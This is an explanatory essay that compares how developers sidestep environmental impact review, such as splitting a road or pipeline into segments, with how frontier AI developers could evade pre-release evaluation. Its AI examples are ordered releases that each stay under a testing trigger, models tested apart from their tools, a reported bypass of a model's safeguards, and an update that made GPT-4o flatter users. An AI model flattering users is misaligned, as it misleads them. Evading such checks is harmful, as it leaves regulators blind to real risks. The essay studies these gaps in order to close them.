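# How Environmental Impact Assessment Gets Circumvented, and What That Predicts for Pre-Deployment AI Evaluations

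## What environmental review and AI pre-release assessment require

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is the study of a project's likely environmental effects before a public authority approves it. The United States made EIA a legal duty with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970 (Congressional Research Service, *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*). Most other countries have since adopted some version of EIA. It mostly covers ordinary projects such as roads, dams, mines, pipelines and runways. The theory is that officials will make better decisions if they have read an honest account of the damage and the alternatives.

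Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, now follow a similar process called pre-deployment evaluation. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, compare the results with rules they wrote beforehand, and report the outcome in a document. The practice is only a few years old, and the laws that require parts of it are newer. Environmental assessment has been the subject of lawsuits for more than fifty years, many of them about agencies and companies that produced the required paperwork but escaped the scrutiny. Those lawsuits can help predict where AI evaluation is likely to go wrong, provided the two systems are similar in the relevant ways.

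### A forest road under NEPA

Suppose a mining company owns land on the far side of a national forest and wants to build nine miles of gravel road through the forest to reach it. The route crosses two trout streams and a stand of old trees.

NEPA binds only federal agencies. If the company built its road on private land with its own money and needed no federal permit, the Act would not apply, no matter how much forest it cleared. Govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the official text of the statute, limits the duty to a "major Federal action", meaning one that the agency in charge determines to be under substantial federal control and responsibility. It excludes private projects with little or no federal money, and private projects whose outcome no federal agency can control. The company could argue that its road is excluded because it is paying for the road itself. But the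 road crosses federal land, the Forest Service can grant or refuse the permit, and agencies ordinarily treat such a permit as a federal action.

The Forest Service must then choose one of three levels of review for the road. The lightest is the categorical exclusion, which exempts a class of actions from individual study because an agency has found them normally harmless. If the agency had an exclusion for short access roads and this road fitted it, the permit could follow after little more than a check for extraordinary circumstances, such as an endangered species on the route, that would require individual review. Since 2023, an agency has also been able to use an exclusion from another agency's list if it consults that agency and tells the public which exclusion it plans to use.

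The middle track is the environmental assessment, or EA. Under the procedural sections of the statute, also on govinfo, an agency writes an EA when it expects no significant effect or does not know whether there will be one. The EA can be up to 75 pages long, and the agency has a year to finish it. The agency then either issues a finding of no significant impact, which closes the review, or decides that the project needs the fullest level of review.

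The agency must prepare an environmental impact statement, or EIS, whenever a significant effect is reasonably foreseeable. The limit is 150 pages, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity, excluding appendices, and the deadline is two years. According to the copy of the US Code in fedlexgraph's *Chapter 55*, an EIS has to set out the foreseeable effects, any unavoidable harm if the project goes ahead, and a reasonable range of alternatives. For the mining road, the alternatives might include a longer route around the old trees, a narrower road, or no road.

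The choice between an EA and an EIS therefore depends largely on whether the effects count as "significant". The company will want an EA, while a local angling club will want an EIS. The agency decides, and it may use any reliable data. It need not commission new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and the cost and delay are not unreasonable. If nobody has counted the trout in those two streams, that gap does not by itself require a count.

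Every lead agency must have procedures that let a project's sponsor prepare the environmental assessment or environmental impact statement under the agency's supervision. The agency must then evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for it. It must also ensure the document's scientific integrity, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's marked-up copy of the National Environmental Policy Act.

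The statute requires an agency to invite public comment only once, when it gives notice that it will prepare an EIS. It must ask for comments on alternatives, impacts and relevant studies. The statute does not require this for an EA. Any other chance to comment depends on each agency's own procedures, because the White House has repealed the regulations that used to bind all agencies. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, which tracks these changes, reports that several departments cut back public comment in mid-2025 and made publishing a draft EIS optional.

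Opponents who think the review inadequate can go to federal court. NEPA gives them no right to sue, so they rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging final decisions of federal agencies. They must show an injury of their own. An angler who fishes the two streams can show one, as can a club with such anglers among its members, but simply caring about forests from another state is not enough. The judge asks whether the agency took a "hard look", meaning that it examined the relevant effects and explained its conclusion. Since a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, the judge must give the agency substantial deference on that question. If the agency misses its deadline, NEPA expressly allows the company to ask a court to set a new one, normally within 90 days.

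Even a challenger who wins may not stop the road, because NEPA's requirements are procedural. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort in a national forest, the Supreme Court held that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. The Forest Service can find that the road will ruin both streams, document this carefully, and still issue the permit. However, the Harvard programme points to many cases in which the process improved a decision because information about a design or an alternative came out in time for someone to use it.

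The European Union sorts projects differently, using lists in its EIA Directive. The directive dates from 1985, and the current version is Directive 2011/92/EU, amended in 2014. It applies to private as well as public projects because it is triggered by the consent a developer needs to build, whether or not central government is involved. One annex lists projects that always require an assessment, including motorways, large dams, oil refineries and new roads of four or more lanes that run for at least ten kilometres. A second annex lists projects that may require one. The national authority screens these case by case or against thresholds set by the member state. The gravel road would fall under the second annex. The company would send the authority a description of the project and its likely effects, and the authority would normally have 90 days to decide whether to require a full assessment.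 If it did, the company would have competent experts prepare the report, and the authority would have to take the findings into account but could still approve the road. Compared with NEPA, the lists leave less room for dispute over whether the biggest projects need an assessment. For everything else, disputes shift to the thresholds and the screening decision.

### An AI model from training to release

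US law has no general permit for releasing an AI model, so developers have no single process to follow. The safety chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice describes the steps most fully. Developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The example here is a hypothetical developer that has signed the Code and is about to train a new frontier model.

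The developer begins with its safety framework, the rules that set which test results require which safeguards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the framework must contain measurable tiers of risk, including at least one not yet reached. One tier might cover models that give a person with an undergraduate degree in biology substantial help in producing a known pathogen. For any model in that tier, the framework might require filters on the model's answers and tighter security around its weights, the files of numbers that make up the model.

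Training takes months, during which the developer runs quick automated tests at points it has chosen, such as each time it has used a certain amount of computing power. At some stage staff start using the model, typically to write code and run experiments. This internal use can go on for weeks before anyone outside the company hears of the model. The Code's full assessment doesn't have to be complete until the model goes on the market, so the quick tests are the main check during training and internal use.

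Signatories then run the main tests, which must always cover four risks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. To test for biological threats, the developer might give the model exam questions or pay experts to try to talk it past its refusals (red teaming). It might also run an uplift study, which compares a group of novices planning laboratory work with the model's help to another group planning the same work without it.

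The developer must then turn the test results into an estimate, in words or numbers, of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It compares this estimate with its tiers, leaving a safety margin for error. The margin must cover errors such as under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out an ability that the model has and that a determined user would find. If the novices who had the model's help did better than the others, but by less than the framework's threshold, the developer places the model below the tier and goes ahead with its existing safeguards. If the result is above the threshold, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again, and the Code allows release only once the developer judges every risk acceptable.

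The developer writes this up in a system card or model report, the document that presents a model's risk assessment to the public or a regulator. Under the Code, the developer sends a report to the EU's AI Office before release, with a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable. CSET points out that signatories only have to publish summaries, and only when the model could be riskier than others on the EU market and publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Large developers generally publish system cards voluntarily and choose what goes in them. After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and must repeat the assessment if the model or its uses change substantially.

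Companies' practice fell short of this when the Code appeared. Reviews from the time, cited by CSET, found that almost no company had defined the level of risk it would accept. In one review, fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for abilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism.

### The AI rules as they stand in December 2026

The European Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the code, but those that sign are presumed to comply. Meta announced that it would not sign. The code's safety chapter covers models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. According to the timetable artificialintelligenceact.eu set out in 2025, the Act's duties applied from 2 August 2025, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market have until 2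 August 2027 to comply.

Three US states have their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require a yearly independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of the three laws requires state approval before release. They also face a risk of federal challenge. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan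 After One Year* describes a Justice Department task force created in January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers inconsistent with its policy.

The federal government tests models under agreements with their developers. Its testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and has since renegotiated both agreements, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or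 removed so that testers could examine the underlying model.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary channel, under which developers may give the government a model up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out reading this as a licence or a permit, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Three agencies set the threshold for review through a classified process, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but has not published it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration declined to hand over key documents even after the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project filed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's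 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Under NEPA, by contrast, anyone can read the criteria that decide which projects get an EIS.

The government can still intervene when review is voluntary. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo that argues for mandatory vetting, Sexton (2026) objects that the order was not based on a systematic evaluation and that the administration never explained why it later lifted the restrictions. Sexton also notes that the testing centre has a budget of $15 million and that developers can withdraw at any time. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the Associated Press reported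 that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

The newest commitments are private. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord that calls for four layers of control over frontier models: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord creates no regulatory requirement and that President Trump described it as morally binding. In December, the companies promised to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs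 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observed that the auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

### What counts as circumvention

Circumvention means following the form of an assessment duty, or a plausible reading of it, while avoiding the scrutiny the duty is meant to ensure. Suppose the Forest Service's exclusion covered roads of up to three miles, and the mining company applied for three roads of three miles each, end to end, a few months apart. Each application would be accurate and fit the exclusion, but no one would study the nine-mile road as a whole.

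A plain violation can be identified without a theory of avoidance, because anyone who compares the conduct with the rule can see the breach. For example, a company sends in bulldozers before it has a permit, or a developer covered by SB 53 releases a model and never publishes a framework.

A lawful exemption can look like circumvention from outside, since no study takes place in either case. The difference is whether the duty to assess was meant for the kind of project or model that went unstudied. If the Forest Service resurfaces an existing road under an exclusion for maintenance, and maintenance is harmless there, the exclusion has worked as intended and saved a year. The same is true for a developer whose small model falls far below the Code's computing threshold.

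An assessment that is wrong through honest error is still an assessment. Biologists may survey the route by an accepted method in a dry year and miss a breeding population, or testers may work hard to draw out a model's hacking ability and a user may draw out more a month later. But a careless survey and one designed to find nothing can produce identical documents. NEPA courts mostly avoid the question of motive by asking what the agency examined and how it explained itself. The same restraint suits AI, where outsiders rarely have evidence of what a company intended. A practice can have the structure of a known method of avoidance even if nobody meant it that way.

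Voluntary schemes complicate the definition of circumvention. A developer that declines to give its model to the federal testing centre neither breaks nor circumvents a rule, because it has no duty to submit the model. But once it has promised an evaluation, it can circumvent that promise by keeping it in form only.

### Who picks the track and supplies the evidence

Both systems give much of the control to the party that wants the project to go ahead. The mining company decides what to apply for, which determines where "the project" begins and ends. It may draft the EA or EIS, and it usually knows the route better than the officials who check the draft. The agency chooses the review track, which is a real check when the applicant is an outsider. But the agency is often the applicant, and the statute's definition of a lead agency starts with the agency that proposed the action. When the Forest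 Service wants a road for its own timber sales, it decides whether the road's effects are significant.

An AI developer holds more of the roles at once. It writes the tiers, picks the trigger points, runs most of the tests, estimates the risk and judges whether that risk is acceptable. CSET sees some protection in fixing the tiers in advance, since the developer then cannot quietly loosen them just before a release. This protection is partial, because the Code lets a developer revise its framework if it records the reasons and sends the new version to the AI Office, and because the developer chose the level of risk it accepts in the first place.

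There are decent reasons to have the developer do the assessment work. An AI developer has the model, the computing power and the people who understand both, just as a mining company has the engineers and the survey maps. A regulator that tried to do all the work itself would need many times its present budget. But delay costs the developer money. An environmental impact statement can take two years, while an environmental assessment takes one and a categorical exclusion takes almost no time. The applicant therefore has a strong reason to describe its project in a way that qualifies for a lighter review, and it writes that description before anyone has collected evidence about streams or trees.

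## Splitting a project into parts that each look minor

The mining company applies for its nine-mile road three miles at a time. American lawyers call this segmentation, which means dividing one project into parts that an agency assesses separately, so that nobody assesses the combined effect. A finding of no significant impact can be accurate for each part, and the agency never writes the full environmental impact statement, which would have compared the whole route with its alternatives.

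Segmentation is hard to prove because almost every road joins another road. Courts have spent fifty years working out which connections make separate roads part of a single project.

### Phasing and tiering

Most large projects proceed in stages, usually for ordinary reasons. *Appropriate Scope of an Environmental Impact Statement*, a 1976 note in the *Duke Law Journal* on the first wave of disputes over splitting projects, found that the practice was widespread for highways and reported two explanations. Planners moved from a map of the whole system to detailed designs for one section at a time, and they had two years to spend money earmarked for a particular project. Either could lead them to split a highway without any intent to avoid review. Building in stages is generally lawful if each stage makes sense by itself or if someone has already studied the whole project.

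In tiering, an agency plans to write a broad review of a programme, then a narrower review of each project within it that relies on the broad one and adds local detail. In the 1980s the federal transit agency compared ways of moving people around a city in its first impact statement, then examined the chosen route in its second. Courts still accept the method. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a short assessment of a logging project in coastal Oregon that relied on the impact statement for a regional plan, because the agency had added analysis of the site.

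The *Duke* note says that a statement on an entire programme can overlook the effects at a particular site, while a statement on one site can miss the combined effects of several sites on a region. Extra statements were also expensive. A nuclear regulator put the average cost of one for a reactor licence at $1.7 million in 1975.

### The tests for where a project ends

Government-wide regulations issued in 1978, and since repealed, required agencies to study "connected actions" together. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the definition in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), a pipeline case. Two actions are connected if one triggers the other, if one cannot go ahead unless the other happens first or at the same time, or if they are interdependent parts of a larger action and depend on it for their justification.

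Courts had meanwhile developed their own test in highway cases. The D.C. Circuit's *Taxpayers Watchdog, Inc. v. Stanley* (1987) lists four factors. The first is whether the segment has logical end points. Three miles of the mining company's gravel road through the forest would have them if they ran from the highway to a campground, but not if they stopped at a stream bank. The second is whether the segment has substantial independent utility, meaning that it would be worth building even if the rest never followed. The third is whether building it forecloses alternatives for the rest, and the fourth is whether approval irretrievably commits federal money to related projects.

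The question about alternatives comes from cases like the San Antonio expressway, which the *Duke* note describes. Texas had divided the expressway into three pieces, with the middle one running through parkland. An appeals court objected that once the state had built the two ends, it would have little choice but to join them through the park. Even a thorough study of the middle piece could have come too late to change the route.

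The independent utility test has drawn the most criticism. The *Duke* note discussed a dam on the Trinity River in Texas that was part of a much larger navigation and flood-control scheme. An appeals court allowed a separate impact statement for the dam because Congress had relied on its local benefits when it approved the funding. The note concluded that the test was either too vague to give predictable results or so generous that agencies would seldom fail it, and proposed asking whether the *effects* of the parts were interrelated. The objection has force because most useful projects have some local benefit. Three cases show how much the test's outcome depends on the facts.

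### A logging road in Idaho

The Forest Service wanted a gravel road into the Jersey Jack area of the Nezperce National Forest, a former roadless area between two wildernesses, so it could sell the timber there. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the agency wrote an environmental assessment of the road that left out the timber sales, found no significant impact, and approved the road in February 1981. By the end of June 1982 it had approved two of the sales, each with its own assessment and finding of no significant impact. It then assessed a third sale in the same way. None of these documents covered the sales together, or the sales and the road together.

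The Forest Service had also promised a tiered review in a 1974 impact statement for the whole forest. It would prepare a separate plan and statement for each area, and would not develop roadless land until those plans existed. It prepared ten of them, but none for Jersey Jack, before it replaced the system under a new law.

Ranchers, outfitters, hunters and conservation groups sued. They lost in the trial court, where the judge thought a joint statement would require "needless speculation" about the sales, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. According to the case summary *Thomas v. Peterson*, the court found that nobody could log the area until the road existed, and that the Forest Service would have had no reason to build it "but for the contemplated timber sales." The agency's regional forester wrote in a letter that upcoming sales depended on completing parts of the road early.

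The court rejected the speculation argument because an agency could not use timber sales to justify a road and then call them too uncertain to study. According to ELR's *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), a summary in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, the judges noted that the sales were definite enough to justify building the road and that the agency had already written assessments for three of them. Hapke (1985), in *Thomas v. Peterson*, described the decision as the first by an appeals court to interpret the connected-actions regulation.

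### Four upgrades to one pipeline

Tennessee Gas Pipeline's 300 Line carries gas from western Pennsylvania towards New Jersey. In 2010 its eastern half was still almost entirely 24-inch pipe. Over the next three years the company laid 30-inch pipe alongside it in four projects. The first covered about 130 miles in eight stretches, with seven gaps between them. The other three filled those gaps with 6.8, 40 and 7.9 miles of pipe. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses interstate pipelines, reviewed each project separately.

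*Delaware Riverkeeper* concerned the third project, the 40-mile one. FERC's assessment recommended a finding of no significant impact and did not consider the other three projects. While FERC was reviewing the third project, the company was building the first and had applications pending for the second and fourth. The environmental groups that sued said the third project cleared 265 acres of forest and the four together permanently deforested 628.

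FERC's lawyers argued that one end point on the line was no more logical than another. The D.C. Circuit replied that by this reasoning, FERC could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections. FERC also argued that each project had independent utility because the company had signed separate shipping contracts for the capacity it added. The judges were not persuaded, because gas did not enter or leave the line between the new segments. Every customer's gas passed through all of them, so the third project had no customers of its own.

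The company's accounts gave further evidence that the projects were connected. The first project's 130 miles added 350,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet of gas), while the third project's 40 miles added 636,000. The later capacity was cheap because the company had already paid for the expensive part, and the company calculated its rates from the costs of both projects. It had also agreed to adjust an early customer's rate if a cheaper expansion followed. The court concluded that the third project, even if useful, did not have independent utility.

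The judges gave timing heavy weight, saying that a ten-year gap between the first project going into service and the third application would have supported treating the projects as separate. Tennessee Gas said it had not known at the outset that it would end up replacing the whole line. The court accepted that this might be true but found that it made no difference, because FERC should have seen the connection once it had the third application and objectors had pointed it out. The court sent the matter back to FERC for more analysis in June 2014, after the company had already built all four projects.

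### Four miles of subway in Los Angeles

In *Taxpayers Watchdog*, the same court had allowed a split. Los Angeles planned an 18.6-mile subway from downtown to North Hollywood and published a final impact statement in 1983. The next year the federal government cut transit funding, and the city's transit agency asked for money to build only the first four miles. The federal transit agency wrote an environmental assessment and found no significant impact. Four months later, methane exploded along the planned route beyond those four miles. Congress barred federal money for the subway unless the city kept its tunnels out of the danger zone, so the planners had to redraw the rest of the line.

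The D.C. Circuit rejected the challengers' argument that nobody could properly assess the first four miles until the city had settled on a whole system. The short line would connect the main railway station with bus and light rail routes and cut the journey across downtown by a quarter. Four possible extensions, all starting from this line, were still under study, as was the option of building nothing more. The funding contract did not oblige the federal government to pay for an extension.

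The explosion was good evidence for the court's view, because the first four miles still made sense after the plan for the rest of the line collapsed. The city had also assessed the full line before shortening it, and the challengers did not dispute the quality of that assessment. The main difference from the Idaho road is that shortening the project had not helped anyone avoid a study.

A deliberate split can pass the tests. ELR's *Macht v. Skinner* (1989) summarises a trial court's refusal to halt a light rail project in Maryland. The state had separated out the portions with no federal funding, and the court allowed this even though the state was clearly trying to avoid NEPA. The project passed the tests because it had logical end points and a use of its own, and it left alternatives open. By contrast, FERC lost a case over a series of projects that the pipeline company may never have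 planned as one.

### Why the 2025 claims failed

In *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, Danko, Hernandez and Wagner reviewed the year's federal appeals court decisions. Four involved claims that an agency had segmented its review, and all four claims failed.

In one of them, FERC had approved 1,000 feet of pipeline across the Mexican border without studying the 157 miles of connecting pipe in Texas, over which it had declined jurisdiction. In another, it had approved a 32-mile pipeline to a new gas turbine in Tennessee without treating the turbine as part of the action. The D.C. Circuit held both times that FERC did not have to treat a facility as connected if FERC had no power to authorise it.

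The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, rejected a claim about a reservoir and a water-treatment area that might one day operate separately. The judges said that separate operation would need a new federal decision, and the agency could review it then. In the fourth case, FERC had assessed the expansion of a north-western gas pipeline without including the replacement of three compressors. The D.C. Circuit accepted that these were independent projects and that FERC had drawn a reasonable line. This case is much closer to *Delaware Riverkeeper* on its facts than the other three are, and it shows how much more deferential the courts had become. Three of the four decisions came after the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer to agencies on the scope of a review.

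A fifth group of challengers, in a Louisiana pipeline case, lost a connected-action argument because they had not raised it in their comments on the draft statement. A related claim succeeded in Washington State, where the Forest Service cut a forest restoration project by 69 percent after a wildfire and moved the burned land into a second project. The Ninth Circuit let the agency reduce the first project without another round of comments, but required it to study the combined effects of the two because the second was reasonably foreseeable. That decision predates the Supreme Court's ruling. *Thomas* and *Delaware Riverkeeper* also rested on regulations that no longer exist, so a lawyer could not count on either result today.

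### European rulings on splitting and size

In *Commission v Ireland* (case C-392/96, decided in 1999), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered Irish rules that required an assessment of peat extraction only from 50 hectares upwards. The court held that a government must consider a project's nature and location as well as its size when setting thresholds, because a small project in a sensitive place can do serious damage. It also held that Ireland had failed to guard against splitting, since many projects below the threshold could together have significant effects. No Irish peat project had ever gone through an assessment, although mechanised digging was destroying bogs of conservation value.

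*Commission v Spain* (case C-227/01, decided in 2004) involved about 13 kilometres of railway on the line between Valencia and Tarragona. The EIA Directive always requires an assessment for long-distance railways, but Spain classed the work as a change to an existing line, which the directive treated more leniently. The court looked at the long-distance line that the section belonged to, reasoning that a government could otherwise cut any railway into short sections and exempt them all.

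American judges start by asking whether the part could stand alone, while the European judges in these two cases started by asking whether the government's reading would defeat the law's purpose. An American court may therefore accept a segment that is useful on its own, even when the European court would reject it.

### How small steps stay under a trigger

Suppose an AI developer's safety framework requires a full assessment whenever a model's score on a test of hacking skill rises by 10 points. The last fully assessed model scored 50, and the developer then makes six releases that each add 4 points.

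| Release | Score | Rise over previous release | Rise over last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 62 | 4 | 12 (full assessment) |
| 4 | 66 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 70 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 74 | 4 | 12 (full assessment) |

If the developer compares each release with the one before, the rise never reaches 10 points, and the developer ends up with a model 24 points above any it has fully assessed. If it compares each release with the last fully assessed model, the third release triggers a full assessment. The baseline then becomes 62, and the sixth release triggers another.

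More generally, suppose each release adds *d* points and the trigger is *T*. If *d* is smaller than *T*, the first method never leads to an assessment, while the second leads to one after *T/d* releases, rounded up.

The second method still leaves a gap, since release 2 reaches the public with an 8-point rise that nobody has fully assessed. To close it, a developer would have to repeat the whole assessment for every patch, including patches that fix safety problems. Measurement error makes the first method worse. If scores vary by 3 points between runs, staff can honestly report that each release looks much like the last, even though a rise of 24 points is far too large to be noise.

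### Where an AI assessment can come apart

The most obvious AI counterpart to splitting a project is the frequent updates companies make to the models they sell. Small updates are an ordinary way to ship software, so a series of them is not evidence that a company is trying to avoid testing. The important factor is the baseline each update is compared with, which has differed between developers' frameworks.

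Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 used the safer baseline, comparing each model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. It required a new assessment if the model was notably more capable, which meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A time limit of this kind catches gradual change however small each step is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relied more on judgement. For a model already in use, it called for new work when OpenAI changed the deployment so significantly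 that the existing reports no longer reasonably applied. The result then depends on whether staff consider only the latest change or all the changes since the reports.

Changes can also interact, so testing each one separately cannot replace a test of the whole. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI had tested the combined update before release, so this was a failure of testing rather than segmentation.

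A developer can also assess a model apart from its tools. A model that can only write text may explain how to break into a network, but the same model may be able to carry out the attack if it has a web browser, a place to run code and the ability to keep working for hours. A developer that tests the model in March and adds the tools in June as a product feature may not regard the June launch as a new model. The split can also fall between companies, when one sells the model and another builds the tools. This resembles the border pipeline and the Tennessee turbine, where the part left out of the review was outside the reviewing agency's authority.

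### Compute and modification thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly used computing power to decide which models need attention. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26. Both laws count operations cumulatively, and SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then used another 2 × 10^25 to improve it would cross the California threshold, although neither run would cross it alone.

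Counting this way deals with splitting but not the other half of the Irish case. Compute is a measure of size and gives little information about what a developer trained the model to do or who will use it. A small model trained on virus research might deserve more scrutiny than a large one trained to translate. The EU Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, but SB 53's definition depends on compute alone.

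A separate threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, such a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Two rounds of modification at a fifth each total 40 percent, which exceeds the threshold only if the rounds are counted together.

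SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to count. The developer therefore chooses which version to compare against and how large a change must be. In the example above, it could lawfully write a rule under which none of the six releases counted, or one under which the third and sixth did. Outsiders have a chance to notice the difference because the rule is published. It is also unclear whether adding a tool counts as modifying a model if the model's weights stay the same.

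### How the EU Code joins the pieces

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the EU code drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, addresses splitting more directly. For most purposes of risk assessment, it defines "model" as all the versions (such as fine-tuned versions or versions with different tools) that together make up the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions. A signatory therefore cannot assess only the well-guarded public version and treat more capable versions as separate models.

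Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its model report after the first assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power at the time of use, and new ways of building the model into other software. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish both the updated report and the full risk assessment behind it before putting the change on the market.

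The baseline here is the reasoning in the last report, so small changes since then add up. By the third release in the example, a case written for a model scoring 50 has to hold for one scoring 62. The Code also requires a signatory to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If the six releases came out a month apart, the first exception could not apply, because the score would have risen by 24.

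On tools, Samwald and colleagues limited the chapter to models, not finished AI systems, but wrote that the assessment should include the surrounding software and computing resources as far as a signatory can reasonably foresee them. That goes further than the two FERC decisions, in which judges let the agency leave out a foreseeable facility because another body controlled it. Samwald and colleagues also told signatories to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which is close to how the European judges read the EIA Directive in the Spanish railway case.

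The word "materially" is the weak point, because the signatory initially decides whether a change is material and has a commercial reason to decide that it is not. A company that judged each 4-point step immaterial without considering the total would be misreading the measure, but the AI Office might learn of this only from the next six-monthly report.

### Independent utility and the model update

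A model update would almost always pass the American test. Its version number and release date give it clear end points, and customers would use version 3 even if version 4 never appeared, just as commuters would have used the four-mile subway. A developer could defend each release as a project in its own right and, under a rule that compares each release with the one before it, might never have to do a full assessment.

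The reasoning in *Delaware Riverkeeper* leads to the opposite result. Version 4 is cheap because the developer has already paid for the long training run behind version 1, much as the third pipeline project was cheap because of the first. Releases also tend to come weeks or months apart, with the next version in development while the current one is being tested. If shared costs and overlapping dates make projects interdependent, then nearly every update belongs to a single project with no end. The D.C. Circuit had faced a similar difficulty in an earlier case about widening a road outside Washington. It observed that each part of a highway network helps traffic on the others, and that if such benefits required joint review, no road project could count as independent.

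The test fails here because a new version of a model usually keeps most of what the old one could do. A study of a road's second three miles can leave out the first three, but a full test of release 6 in the example covers all 24 points, even if nobody tested releases 1 to 5. Splitting a model's progress can therefore only prevent a study, not reduce what it covers. A regulator can ask how much the model has changed since its last full assessment, instead of whether a release is useful by itself.

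The older tests work better for tools, because a developer adds a tool separately. Software that lets a model operate a computer has little use without a model, and the model cannot break into a network without such software. The developer would not have built one without the other, and the Ninth Circuit found the same about the road and the timber in Idaho.

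## Exempt categories and lighter tracks

An applicant can also avoid a full study without splitting the project if the whole project belongs to a class that the rules already treat as harmless. NEPA's version is the categorical exclusion. The EU Code has a lighter track for models that are no riskier than an earlier one. In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether the company's safety framework contained an exemption.

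### How an exclusion works

An agency creates an exclusion for a kind of action before it considers any particular project. Staff collect evidence that such actions have normally done no significant harm, typically from past environmental assessments with findings of no significant impact, inspections of finished projects, and other agencies' experience. The agency then writes a definition, often with limits on size or location, and adds it to its NEPA procedures, usually after inviting public comment. Congress has also written some exclusions into law.

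Even when a project fits the definition, an official must check it for extraordinary circumstances, and this is often the only time anyone looks at the actual site. The Forest Service's list includes protected species, wetlands, floodplains and historic sites. The presence of a listed feature does not automatically rule out the exclusion, because the agency has long considered how badly the project would affect that feature. A road near a stream with endangered trout could still qualify if no sediment would reach the water; otherwise, it goes back to individual review.

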